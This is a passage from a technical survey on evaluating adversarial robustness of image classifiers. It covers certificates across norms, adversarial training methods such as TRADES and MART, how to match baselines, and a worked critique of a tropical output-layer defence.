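Comparing certified accuracies across different norms causes worse confusion. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet and lists it beside IBP-type networks. BRONet has 70.6% certified accuracy and the IBP network has 35.3%, but BRONet's figure is for an l2 radius of 36/255 and IBP's is for an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Under an l-infinity attack at 8/255, the order reverses, with 21.0% accuracy for BRONet and 35.4% for IBP. At 2/255, BRONet is ahead again, with 68.8% accuracy under attack against 65.8% for SABR, but only SABR has a certificate for that budget.

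Converting a certificate from one norm to another weakens it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an l2 radius of r covers every l-infinity change up to r/55.4. An l2 radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees only 0.65/255 in l-infinity. A radius of 0.5 guarantees about 2.3/255, so the smoothed classifier with 57.0% certified accuracy at that radius has at least that accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 2/255. This is slightly more than tuned IBP's 56.0%, and the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy is much higher. However, the smoothed classifier benefited from large pretrained models, and its guarantee holds only with high confidence.

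*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this conversion for its own results. The attack it considers may change each feature of the network traffic by 0.05, which can add up to an l2 length of 0.19 to 0.26. The paper's main certified radii are smaller, at 0.05 and 0.15, and it states that they do not fully cover the attack.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

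Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their central point is that a certificate gives a distance within which a classifier's answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a horse so that the classifier labels it "ship", the altered picture may have its own certificate, which guarantees that small changes won't restore the right answer. Even a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certificate for every input.

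They also point out that an attacker is not limited to the norm the certificate covers, and may rotate the picture instead of making small changes to its pixels. Certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, which narrows the search. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protection, and warn of "security theater".

The point about wrong answers is correct, and Brau and colleagues make it too. It matters most in use, when nobody knows the right label. On a labelled test set, certified accuracy already accounts for this by counting only correct answers, so a classifier that always answered "horse" would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Whether revealing certificates helps attackers depends on what they already know. Under the white-box assumption, attackers can compute the certificates themselves, so keeping these secret protects only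 systems whose details are also secret.

Cullen and colleagues discuss two objections to their position. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction about people's behaviour mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees that turned into advertising. The second objection is that certification is still basic research for specialists, who understand its limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that less technical people will make decisions based on the same claims, and will need to know which perturbations a guarantee covers.

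Researchers can still use certificates to compare two defences on the same labelled images, but a higher certified accuracy does not by itself prove that a defence is more robust. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the advantage is proven only if the defence's certified accuracy exceeds the baseline's accuracy under attack at that radius. Even then, the proof does not cover rotated images.

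## Controlled comparisons with adversarially trained networks

An attack or a proof can show how robust a network is, but not what made it robust. To find that out, researchers train a second network without the defence and test both in the same way. If the defence moves decision boundaries, the most informative second network is usually an adversarially trained one.

### One step of adversarial training

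Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues proposed lowering the average worst-case loss instead:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a training image, y is its label, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as those that change no value by more than 8/255. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack, usually PGD.

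In a common CIFAR-10 recipe, each training step uses a batch of 128 images. The program moves each image to a random point within the perturbation budget and takes ten PGD steps of 2/255. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. This takes eleven gradient computations, compared with one for an ordinary training step.

The small classifier from the first section, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1, illustrates how such a step moves a boundary. Suppose the point (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class A and the l-infinity budget is 0.4. PGD finds (0.1, 0.1), where the loss is 0.85, compared with 0.08 at the original point. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 (which scales the change in the weights) changes the score to about 3.006x₁ + 4.006x₂ − 0.943. The l-infinity distance from (0.5, 0.5) to the boundary rises from 0.357 to 0.366. An ordinary update would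 have raised it only to 0.358, because the classifier already gave class A a high probability at the original point, which made the gradient there small. In a real batch, images of other classes pull the boundary the other way, so the result is a compromise.

### TRADES and MART

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right without an attack but that lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary.

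Accuracy on natural inputs and accuracy under attack can conflict. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier with no natural error has a boundary within ε of every input, so an attack that can move inputs by up to ε raises its error to 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same label has no boundary, so its error is 50% with or without an attack.

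Their method, TRADES, therefore gives each part its own term in the loss:

cross-entropy on the clean image + β × (largest divergence between the network's confidences on the clean and the perturbed image).

The divergence used is Kullback–Leibler (KL), which is zero when the two sets of confidences are identical. In a two-class problem, an attack that lowers confidence in the right answer from 90% to 50% gives a divergence of 0.37. Zhang, Xing and colleagues describe this term as pushing the boundary away from the data, and a larger β gives it more weight.

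The divergence term does not use the label, so it also rewards a network for giving the same wrong answer before and after an attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) took the 13% of training images that an adversarially trained network got wrong and retrained the network without perturbing those images. Robustness fell sharply. It fell only slightly when they did the same with an equal number of images that the network had got right.

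Their method, MART, concentrates on the misclassified images. Its loss is

cross-entropy on the perturbed image + margin term + λ × divergence × (1 − confidence in the correct class on the clean image).

The margin term, −log(1 − largest wrong-class confidence), penalises confidence in the strongest competing class. The last factor weights the divergence. It is 0.1 for an image that the network classifies correctly with 90% confidence, and 0.8 for one where it gives the correct class only 20%.

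*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) compares the three methods in one setup at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, using a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers and 36 million parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured against a combination of strong attacks. The last two columns are for training with 500,000 extra images from the web, labelled by a separate classifier.

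| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.9 | 50.8 | 90.9 | 58.4 |
| TRADES | 82.7 | 51.9 | 88.4 | 59.5 |
| MART | 80.5 | 51.9 | 90.5 | 58.3 |

The results without extra images fit the theory behind TRADES. Compared with plain adversarial training, TRADES lowered the boundary error from 34.1% to 30.8% but raised the natural error from 15.2% to 17.3%, for a net gain of 1.1 points.

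### Why these methods became the standard comparison

Adversarial training leaves the boundary flatter and farther from the images, as a boundary-altering defence should and as the geometric measurements showed. Its robustness has largely survived stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored less than two points lower under AutoAttack in 2020 than under their own strongest direct attack in 2017. TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. In 2026 Wang and colleagues, in their work on images near the boundary, still described plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART as solid benchmarks.

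The methods can still produce gradient masking. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART that scored 71.1% under 20 steps of PGD but 60.6% under stronger attacks. They found another case by changing only the loss that PGD maximises during plain adversarial training. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss raised robust accuracy from 53.9% to 54.7% under a PGD test that used the same margin loss, but lowered it from 50.8% to 48.8% under the stronger attacks.

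### How a weak baseline creates a false gain

Networks trained in the ordinary way seldom get worse on test images if training continues, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks do. Training recipes usually cut the learning rate tenfold at set points. Shortly after the first cut, their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. By the end of training, its robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on perturbed training images was still going down. They called this robust overfitting and found it on three other datasets.

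The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network saved at the point in training where it performed best. The released TRADES code already stopped one epoch after the first learning-rate cut, whereas earlier adversarially trained baselines had usually run to the end. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain adversarial training early, it matched the 56.6% robust accuracy reported in the TRADES paper. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

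Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found a similar problem with weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Of the 21 methods whose settings they listed, eight used a value of 0.0005, nine used 0.0002 and four used 0.0001. In plain adversarial training of a WRN-34-10, increasing weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised robust accuracy from 49.5% to 56.6% under ten steps of PGD, and from 46.4% to 52.2% under AutoAttack.

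Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so checking it would not have exposed the badly tuned baseline. Pang and colleagues also plotted slices through the input space, in which the larger weight decay left wider margins around the image. A new method that uses a better weight decay could therefore move the boundary for reasons unrelated to its central idea.

The table shows how much these two settings can distort a comparison. Each entry is the robust accuracy of TRADES minus that of plain adversarial training, in percentage points. The first row uses Rice and colleagues' results under PGD, where the better setting is early stopping. The second row uses Pang and colleagues' results under AutoAttack, where the better setting is a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002.

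| Setting | Worse for both | Better for both | Better for TRADES only | Better for baseline only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | +0.8 | −0.9 | +7.3 | −7.4 |
| Weight decay | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.1 | −1.3 |

The two methods are within about two points of each other when the settings match, but either can look clearly better when the settings differ. Small differences between PGD implementations changed Rice and colleagues' scores by up to 1.6 points, so the signs of the small entries in the first row mean little.

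Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent improvements on adversarial training. But Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES stayed 1.1 points ahead of plain adversarial training even when they stopped both early. Their ten runs of the plain baseline had a spread of only 0.23 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, when they trained the baseline at a budget of 9.6/255 and still tested it at 8/255, it reached 51.8%, almost the same as TRADES. The remaining advantage of TRADES may therefore come mostly from tuning.

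### Width, activation, extra data and what came later

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to see how robust adversarial training could make them without a new defence. On the WRN-28-10, the 500,000 extra images added the most, 7.6 points. Averaging the weights over the course of training added 1.4 points without the extra images and 0.7 with them. Replacing the ReLU activation with a smooth function called Swish added 0.8 points without the extra images and 1.1 with them. Other smooth functions did not help consistently.

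Larger networks were more robust, and depth sometimes mattered more than width. A 46-layer network scored almost a point higher than a wider 28-layer one that took about the same time to train. Robust accuracy rose from 57.3% with 200,000 extra images to 59.1% with 500,000, then fell to 58.9% with a million, probably because the added images were less like those in CIFAR-10.

"Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples" combined TRADES, weight averaging, Swish and a network of 267 million parameters, and reached 57.2% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images and 65.9% with them. The previous records were 53.7% and 59.5%. A hypothetical 2020 defence with 56% accuracy without extra images would have beaten the previous record but done worse than this combination of existing techniques.

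Since then, most of the progress has come from larger networks and from image generators, which can supply far more training pictures than the web searches did. Bartoldson and colleagues reached their 73.71% this way in 2024. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises this line of work as showing that robust accuracy rises with the size of the network and of the dataset but levels off near 90%. That figure must be a projection, since it is well above the best measured score. Better generated images also make training more efficient, while poor ones limit the gain from a larger dataset.

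A baseline therefore goes out of date even if nobody invents a new defence. An adversarially trained network that was competitive in 2020 is now more than 15 points behind the best one.

### What a matched baseline must share

The table lists the main things a matched baseline must share with the defence. For each, it gives an example of how much a mismatch can change the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the figures come from strong attacks except the one for the stopping point, which comes from PGD.

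| What must match | Example of a mismatch | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18 or WRN-34-10 (Pang and colleagues) | 3.7 |
| Training data | With or without 500,000 extra images (Gowal and colleagues) | 7.6 |
| Training compute | Fast one-step or full ten-step training (Pang and colleagues) | 8.1 |
| Training budget | 8/255 or 9.6/255 (Gowal and colleagues) | 1.0 |
| Checkpoint rule | Last or best checkpoint (Rice and colleagues) | 8.2 |
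| Tuning effort | Weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.0005 (Pang and colleagues) | 5.8 |
| Random seed | Typical spread between repeated runs (Gowal and colleagues) | 0.2 |

Many published gains are between one and three points, so almost any of these mismatches could account for one.

Compute is the hardest item to match exactly. If a defence doubles the compute needed for each training step, training the baseline for twice as long may not help, because of robust overfitting. It is fairer to use the extra compute in whatever way most improves the baseline, such as training a larger network. If the baseline's network is larger, the paper should also report a same-size baseline, since the architectures no longer match.

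A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Choosing the one with the best score on the test images gives an optimistic result, so researchers usually choose it on a validation set, a group of training images held back for the purpose. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 images and reached 53.1% robust accuracy, only 0.2 percentage points below the 53.3% they reached when they chose on the test images. The attack used for this choice should be strong, because a weak attack could favour a checkpoint with masked gradients.

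Equal tuning effort means giving both methods a similar number of trials over similarly wide ranges. Otherwise, luck alone can produce an apparent gain. Suppose repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, as in Gowal and colleagues' ten runs, and a researcher tries 30 settings of a new defence that all work only as well as the baseline. The best of the 30 will score about 0.5 points above average, which will look like a small improvement if the researcher compares it with a single run of the baseline.

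The same spread indicates how many seeds a comparison needs. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.33 points, so a gap below roughly 0.7 could easily be chance. With five runs of each method, the standard error falls to 0.15. These standard errors exclude the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which more seeds cannot reduce.

### Matching the norm

A mismatch in the norm can change what a comparison measures. Gowal and colleagues used the same settings to train one network for l-infinity changes of 8/255 and another for l2 changes of 128/255 (0.50). Trained without extra images, the networks scored 57.2% and 74.5%, each on the test for its own norm. The 17-point gap does not mean that the second network is more robust, since the tests allowed different changes.

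Neither budget contains the other. An l-infinity attacker at 8/255 can change all 3,072 values by that amount, for an l2 length of 1.74, over three times the l2 attacker's limit. The l2 attacker can put the whole budget into one value and change it by 128/255, 16 times the l-infinity limit.

Protection against one attacker can fail against the other, even when the decision boundary is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at an l2 distance of 0.6 from an image, just out of the l2 attacker's reach. If all the pixel values influence the score equally, its l-infinity distance is only 0.6/55.4, or about 2.8/255, so the l-infinity attacker crosses it easily. Now suppose the score depends on a single pixel value and the boundary is 10/255 away. The l-infinity attacker cannot reach it, but the l2 attacker's budget is more than ten times the change needed.

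BRONet, the Lipschitz-bounded network from the comparison of certificates, was trained for l2 robustness. This training protected it well against l-infinity attacks at 2/255 but poorly at 8/255, where its accuracy was only 21.0%.

If a defence targets l2 attacks, its baseline should be trained against l2 attacks with the same budget. A baseline trained against l-infinity attacks but tested under l2 would be at a disadvantage unrelated to the defence. A defence meant to protect against attacks in several norms needs a baseline trained against all of them, and Rice and colleagues cite extensions of adversarial training that do this.

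### The two-by-two design

Many defences combine a new component with adversarial training. To separate their effects, researchers can train four networks: one with both, one with only the component, one with only adversarial training, and one with neither. One such component is label smoothing, which trains a network towards, say, 90% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%. Some researchers have proposed it as a way to imitate adversarial training with less computation. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255.

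| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 0.0% | 48.5% |
| With label smoothing | Broken by adaptive or longer attacks | 49.2% |

The undefended network in the top left tests the attack. If that network keeps much of its accuracy under attack, the attack is too weak to evaluate the other three.

Testing a network with only the new component shows whether that component provides robustness by itself. A high score needs to be checked with especially careful attacks, because few methods other than adversarial training have kept their scores under such attacks. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which label smoothing fails this test, so it cannot replace adversarial training.

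The matched baseline is a network with adversarial training but without the added component. Comparing it with a network that has both shows whether the component adds anything to a method that already works. For label smoothing, the gain is 0.7 points under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues tried four strengths of smoothing on each of two architectures, and all eight networks beat their baseline. However, the eight comparisons rely on only two baseline runs, which makes the evidence weaker than it seems, since an unlucky baseline run would inflate every gain measured against it.

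The four results together can also show that a component overlaps with adversarial training. Suppose the component raises robust accuracy from 0% to 30% in ordinary training but only from 48% to 49% in adversarial training. If a strong adaptive attack confirms the 30%, the component probably moves the boundary much as adversarial training does. If it doesn't, the 30% was due to masking. If a paper reports only the first comparison, readers can't tell that the component is nearly redundant.

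### An example from 2026

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an added component, which they call A3, under three kinds of adversarial training. It is unrelated to Yao and colleagues' attack-search program of the same name.

A3 is a small module near the end of a network, where the internal signals form several hundred channels. It selects some channels with a learned mask, adds up the strength of all the signals (s₁) and of the selected ones (s₂), and computes

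f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).

In its normal mode, the module multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 100 and s₂ is 30, f is 0.74, so the selected channels shrink to about a quarter of their strength and the others to about three quarters. During training, the module also produces an amplified version of the signals, and two extra loss terms push the network to do better with the weakened version than with the amplified one.

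The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent, and the gains in points.

| Network | Training | AutoAttack, without A3 | AutoAttack, with A3 | Gain, AutoAttack | Gain, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial | 44.3 | 47.3 | +3.0 | +9.5 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 47.0 | 49.3 | +2.3 | +3.5 |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 45.9 | 47.3 | +1.4 | +6.9 |
| WRN-34-10 | Plain adversarial | 48.2 | 51.6 | +3.4 | +6.8 |
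| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 49.3 | 51.4 | +2.1 | +5.5 |
| WRN-34-10 | MART | 48.5 | 50.6 | +2.1 | +5.3 |

The gain appears in all six pairs, so it does not depend on one training method. The module makes the ResNet-18 only 2% larger, which rules out extra capacity as the main cause. Clean accuracy fell by about a point at most, and it rose with MART on the ResNet-18.

However, PGD exaggerates the gain in every row, by a factor of more than four in one case. Another of the team's experiments, in which they switched off the module in a trained ResNet-18, helps to explain why. Under AutoAttack, the network still scored 46.7% without the module, so 2.4 of the 3.0 points had come from the way A3 changed training, and the active module added only 0.6. Under PGD, the active module accounted for 7.1 of the 9.5 points, so its main effect at test time seems to be making PGD less effective.

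The module may do this through its mask, which is partly random. When Gonçalves and colleagues replaced it with a fixed threshold, most of the gain under PGD disappeared, while the AutoAttack score fell by only half a point. A useful adaptive attack would build adversarial examples with the module switched off and try them on the complete network. It could also average gradients over any randomness that remains at test time.

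The baselines are also weaker than they could be. With plain adversarial training, Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.3% for A3, and their WRN-34-10 reached 52.2%, compared with 51.6%. However, their networks had lower clean accuracy than the A3 ones (82.5% compared with 84.4% on the ResNet-18). Both recipes use the same weight decay, but Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate much later and kept the best checkpoint, so robust overfitting may have weakened the A3 baselines.

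A3 probably does improve adversarial training under Gonçalves and colleagues' settings. To find out whether A3 improves a well-tuned baseline, someone would have to add it to Pang and colleagues' recipe. All six pairs include adversarial training, so we can't tell from them what the module does in an ordinary network.

### Matched or strongest?

Researchers can test whether a change helps by comparing the resulting network with a matched baseline, but they need to compare it with the strongest published model to judge whether anyone should use it instead of existing ones.

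If a paper claims only that a change improves training, it doesn't need to beat the record. A ResNet-18 with A3 is 26 points less robust than Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but that network is much larger and had far more training data, so we can't tell from the gap whether A3 works.

A defence claimed to be the most robust needs to be compared with the strongest published model, at the same norm and perturbation budget and under the same rules about training data. Wang and colleagues note that papers on adversarial training conventionally use no extra data unless they state otherwise. Without such a rule, "state of the art" can mislead. For example, a 2020 defence that used extra images and scored 60% robust accuracy would have beaten Gowal and colleagues' best network trained without extra images by almost three points, but lost to their best network trained with them by almost six.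 Published models also differ in clean accuracy, so robust accuracy alone does not settle which is preferable.

Testing a change on a strong recipe as well as a plain one helps even when the claim is modest, because gains often shrink when changes are combined. Pang and colleagues found that the gains from label smoothing and smooth activations were not simply additive, and that smooth activations helped a small network more than a large one. A change that gains three points over plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18 might gain much less when added to a recipe that already uses TRADES, weight averaging and a large set of generated images.

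### Is adversarial training too expensive to require?

Requiring every paper to include an adversarially trained baseline could exclude researchers with little computing power. Gowal and colleagues needed an hour and a half on 32 specialised processor cores to train one WRN-28-10. Training four networks with five seeds each would take 20 such runs, although those without adversarial training would need less computation.

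Using released models saves some of this work. Gowal et al. and Rice et al. have published trained networks, and the MART code repository (Wang, Zou et al., 2020) includes several. Researchers can use these to check an attack or compare a defence with the best published results. The networks can serve as matched baselines only if the defence leaves training unchanged or happens to use the same training recipe.

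Fast adversarial training is one method that needs less compute. It takes one attack step per batch instead of ten, and Pang and colleagues ran it for 15 passes through the data instead of 110, which reduced the gradient computations for each training image from roughly 1,210 to 30. Their WRN-34-10 reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack this way, compared with 52.2% for full training.

The 8-point loss is acceptable if the defence uses the same fast training, because the comparison is still matched, but not if a fully trained defence is compared with a fast baseline. Training with few attack steps can also mask gradients, so the evaluator still has to test the baseline with a strong attack.

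For most authors, using a smaller network is the better way to reduce compute. Rice and colleagues trained each of their ResNet-18 networks on a single consumer graphics card. A carefully matched comparison on a ResNet-18 is better evidence of a change's effect than an unmatched one on a large network. The compute required is a good reason to excuse authors from training record-sized models, but a weak one for omitting a matched baseline.

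### Baselines by type of claim

A defence that perturbs its training images also needs a network trained with random noise as a baseline, because part of its effect may come from the added variety in the training data rather than the choice of perturbation. In Piwek and colleagues' experiment with spirals, random noise simplified the decision boundary almost as much as adversarial training did.

In high dimensions, though, noise should give much less protection against attacks. Random noise with an l2 length of 1.74, the most that an 8/255 attacker can use, typically moves a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.03 towards a flat boundary. Beating noise training is therefore a fairly easy test, and a defence that fails it has shown no benefit from its own method.

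The table gives the baselines that suit each kind of claim. Certified defences also need the certified baselines described in the discussion of proofs.

| Claim | Undefended network | Noise augmentation | Matched adversarial training | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change makes an ordinary network robust | Yes, with the same design and data | If the change perturbs inputs | Yes, to show how large the effect is | No |
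| The change can replace adversarial training | Yes | If the change perturbs inputs | Yes, with equal compute and tuning | No |
| The change improves adversarial training | Yes, with and without the change | If the change adds noise | Yes, plain and TRADES, over several seeds | Optional, as a stronger recipe to build on |
| Noise or smoothing makes the network robust | Yes | Yes, at the same noise level | Yes | No |
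| The defence gives equal robustness for less compute | To check the attack | No | Yes, one at full cost and one at equal cost | No |
| The defence is the most robust available | To check the attack | No | Yes, to show what caused the lead | Yes, with the same norm, budget and data rules |

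## A worked case: the tropical output layer

*Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (Pasque, Teska et al., 2024) proposes a defence that replaces only the last layer of an image classifier, which changes the shape of its decision boundary. The paper compares the defence with undefended and adversarially trained networks, and how effective it looks depends heavily on which of these is the baseline.

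### How the layer works

The earlier layers of a classifier turn a picture into a short list of numbers called features. An ordinary last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these features. The tropical layer instead learns a centre for each class, a list of the same length as the features. It subtracts each centre from the features and takes the largest difference minus the smallest, which is called the tropical distance. The network returns the class with the nearest centre. The name comes from tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication.

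Suppose there are three features, class A has its centre at (0, 0, 0), and class B has its centre at (4, 1, 0). A picture with features (5, 9, 0) differs from A's centre by 5, 9 and 0, so its distance to A is 9. It differs from B's centre by 1, 8 and 0, so its distance to B is 8 and the answer is B. If an attacker lowers the first feature to 3, the differences from B become −1, 8 and 0. Both distances are then 9, so the point (3, 9, 0) lies on the decision boundary. (The published code also adds a learned offset to each distance, which shifts the ties.)

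There is reason to expect some robustness from this design, because if no feature changes by more than e, a tropical distance changes by at most 2e, however many features there are. A weighted sum can change by e times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which may be much more with 64 features. But this bound covers only the last layer. The earlier layers are ordinary and can still turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features, so the last layer's geometry does not by itself determine how far a picture is from the decision boundary.

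### The networks and the attacks

Pasque and colleagues used a small network with three convolutional layers for MNIST and for SVHN, which has digits from photographs of house numbers, and a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. They gave each network one of three last layers: an ordinary one (the "ReLU" network), the tropical one, or a maxout layer, which scores a class by the largest of 100 learned combinations of features minus the largest of another 100. They trained all three both normally and on adversarial examples made with l-infinity PGD.

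This is the two-by-two design with an extra row for maxout. The ReLU and tropical networks have the same number of parameters, 23,666,378 on CIFAR-10, so they are close to a matched pair. The maxout network tests whether any last layer built from maxima would do as well. It is an imperfect control because each of its combinations uses all the features, while a tropical distance depends on only two at a time.

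The MNIST and SVHN experiments also included a network trained with MMR, a penalty that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The CIFAR-10 experiments left MMR out because it would have taken too much compute with a ResNet-50.

The l-infinity budget was 0.1 on MNIST and 4/255 on the other two datasets, half the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The l2 budget was the l2 norm of a change that uses the full l-infinity budget on every pixel value, which is 0.87 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no budget. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the correct class's lead over its rival, and counts as successful whenever the predicted class changes.

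### Three baselines on CIFAR-10

The table gives error rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| Network | Clean | PGD, l-infinity 4/255 | PGD, l2 0.87 | Carlini–Wagner, no budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 29.61 | 86.72 | 88.60 | 85.48 |
| Tropical | 29.13 | 71.54 | 73.39 | 60.1 |
| ReLU, adversarially trained | 32.01 | 65.08 | 67.46 | 85.31 |
| Tropical, adversarially trained | 31.69 | 64.67 | 67.08 | 66.35 |

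The tropical layer looks strong compared with the undefended ReLU network. It lowers the error under l-infinity PGD by 15.2 points without reducing clean accuracy. Maxout, at 95.31%, does worse than both.

The tropical network's error under attack is 6.5 points higher than the adversarially trained ReLU network's, but its error on unaltered images is about 3 points lower. It might suit someone who cares more about unaltered images, but on this evidence it can't replace adversarial training.

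Once both networks are adversarially trained, the tropical layer is ahead by only 0.41 points. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of this difference could be as large as 0.7 points, and the paper does not report how much results vary between repeated training runs. The adversarially trained maxout network scored 64.98%, so the choice of last layer made almost no difference.

Pasque and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that adversarial training straightens the boundary, cancelling the effect of the tropical layer. Another explanation is that part of the layer's 15-point gain came from gradient masking, which adversarial training removed. The PGD columns fit both explanations.

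All these networks are weak by the standards of the field. A clean error near 30% is very high for CIFAR-10, where the undefended ResNet-18 in Gomes's tests had 2.5%. The adversarially trained ReLU network has 34.9% robust accuracy at 4/255, while Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, had 48.5% at twice that budget and under AutoAttack. Any benefit from the tropical layer in these networks may therefore not carry over to better-trained ones.

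### When PGD flatters the baseline

On SVHN, the tropical layer seems to do harm under l-infinity PGD, with an error of 68.65% against 61.88% for the plain ReLU network. The team also ran SPSA, an attack with the same budget that estimates the direction to move in from random trial changes instead of the network's gradients. The table gives the errors from both attacks, in per cent.

| Network | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, SPSA | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, SPSA |
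|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.44 | 30.33 | 61.88 | 85.67 |
| Tropical | 8.74 | 3.91 | 68.65 | 36.33 |
| MMR | 0.78 | 12.54 | 31.46 | 75.51 |
| ReLU, adversarially trained | 3.19 | 2.94 | 35.74 | 28.60 |
| Tropical, adversarially trained | 3.21 | 2.77 | 37.20 | 31.04 |

SPSA was a much stronger attack than PGD on the ReLU and MMR networks, which is a sign of gradient masking. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports the same sign for two other defences. PGD therefore underestimated the vulnerability of both networks, and the undefended baseline looked more robust than it was.

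Under the more successful attack on each SVHN network, the error is 85.67% for ReLU and 68.65% for tropical, so the tropical layer is 17 points ahead. The same correction changes the MMR results even more. MMR is by far the best network on MNIST under PGD, with an error of 0.78%, but its error under the more successful attack is at least 12.54%, compared with 8.74% for the tropical network.

Even with the correction, the tropical layer does worse than adversarial training. On SVHN, the adversarially trained ReLU network has an error of 35.74%, about half that of the normally trained tropical network. When both networks are adversarially trained, the tropical network's error is 1.5 points higher, roughly the same as the gap on clean images (11.09% for the tropical network against 9.41% for the ReLU network).

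These corrected figures are only lower bounds on the true errors. The tropical network's bound may be looser, because PGD relies on gradients through the tropical layer. Pasque and colleagues observed distances between about 5 and 30, so the gap between two scores could reach 25, where the cross-entropy loss is almost flat. They did not run AutoAttack, whose targeted DLR and Square attacks would have partly addressed both weaknesses.

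### Why the Carlini–Wagner result is not evidence of distance

The tropical network's most striking result came under the Carlini–Wagner attack, where its error on MNIST was 5.97%, compared with 99.25% for the ReLU network. Pasque and colleagues conclude that the tropical network is especially robust against this attack.

An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should always succeed, so if it fails, the search has failed, wherever the decision boundary is. Mahmood and colleagues saw this failure in an undefended ballot-reading network, which kept 16% robust accuracy under one iterative attack that could change every pixel completely.

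The other columns confirm that the search missed adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, l2 PGD raised the tropical network's error to 73.39% with perturbations of l2 norm at most 0.87. The Carlini–Wagner attack reached only 60.1%, although it could use perturbations of any size. So for at least 13% of the test images, PGD found an adversarial example and Carlini–Wagner did not. The same subtraction gives at least 21.6% on MNIST and 32.9% on SVHN. The attack also did slightly worse than l2 PGD on the plain ReLU network for CIFAR-10, so it was probably badly configured as well as unsuited to the tropical layer.

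Adversarial training also made the tropical network look easier to attack. Its error under Carlini–Wagner rose from 5.97% to 22.38% on MNIST and from 42.20% to 93.75% on SVHN, while its error under PGD fell on both. The paper interprets this as a sign that adversarial training makes tropical networks less robust. More likely, adversarial training made the attack's search easier, so it found more of the existing adversarial examples.

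The average length of the successful changes is also inconclusive. It suggests that the tropical network's boundary is more distant than the ReLU network's on CIFAR-10 (0.87 against 0.55) but closer on MNIST (1.48 against 2.28). Each average covers only the pictures on which the attack on that network succeeded, so the two networks' averages come from different pictures.

### An attack that fits the layer

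The three-feature example shows how the search can stall. At (5, 9, 0), both distances depend on the second and third features, so a small change to any feature leaves the gap between them at exactly 1. The gradient of the gap is therefore zero, although the boundary is only 2 away along the first feature. The attack's other term, the size of the change, then pulls the search back to where it began. Regions like this are a good description of gradient masking. Pasque and colleagues draw them for a simple two-class case and offer them as a possible reason for the robustness.

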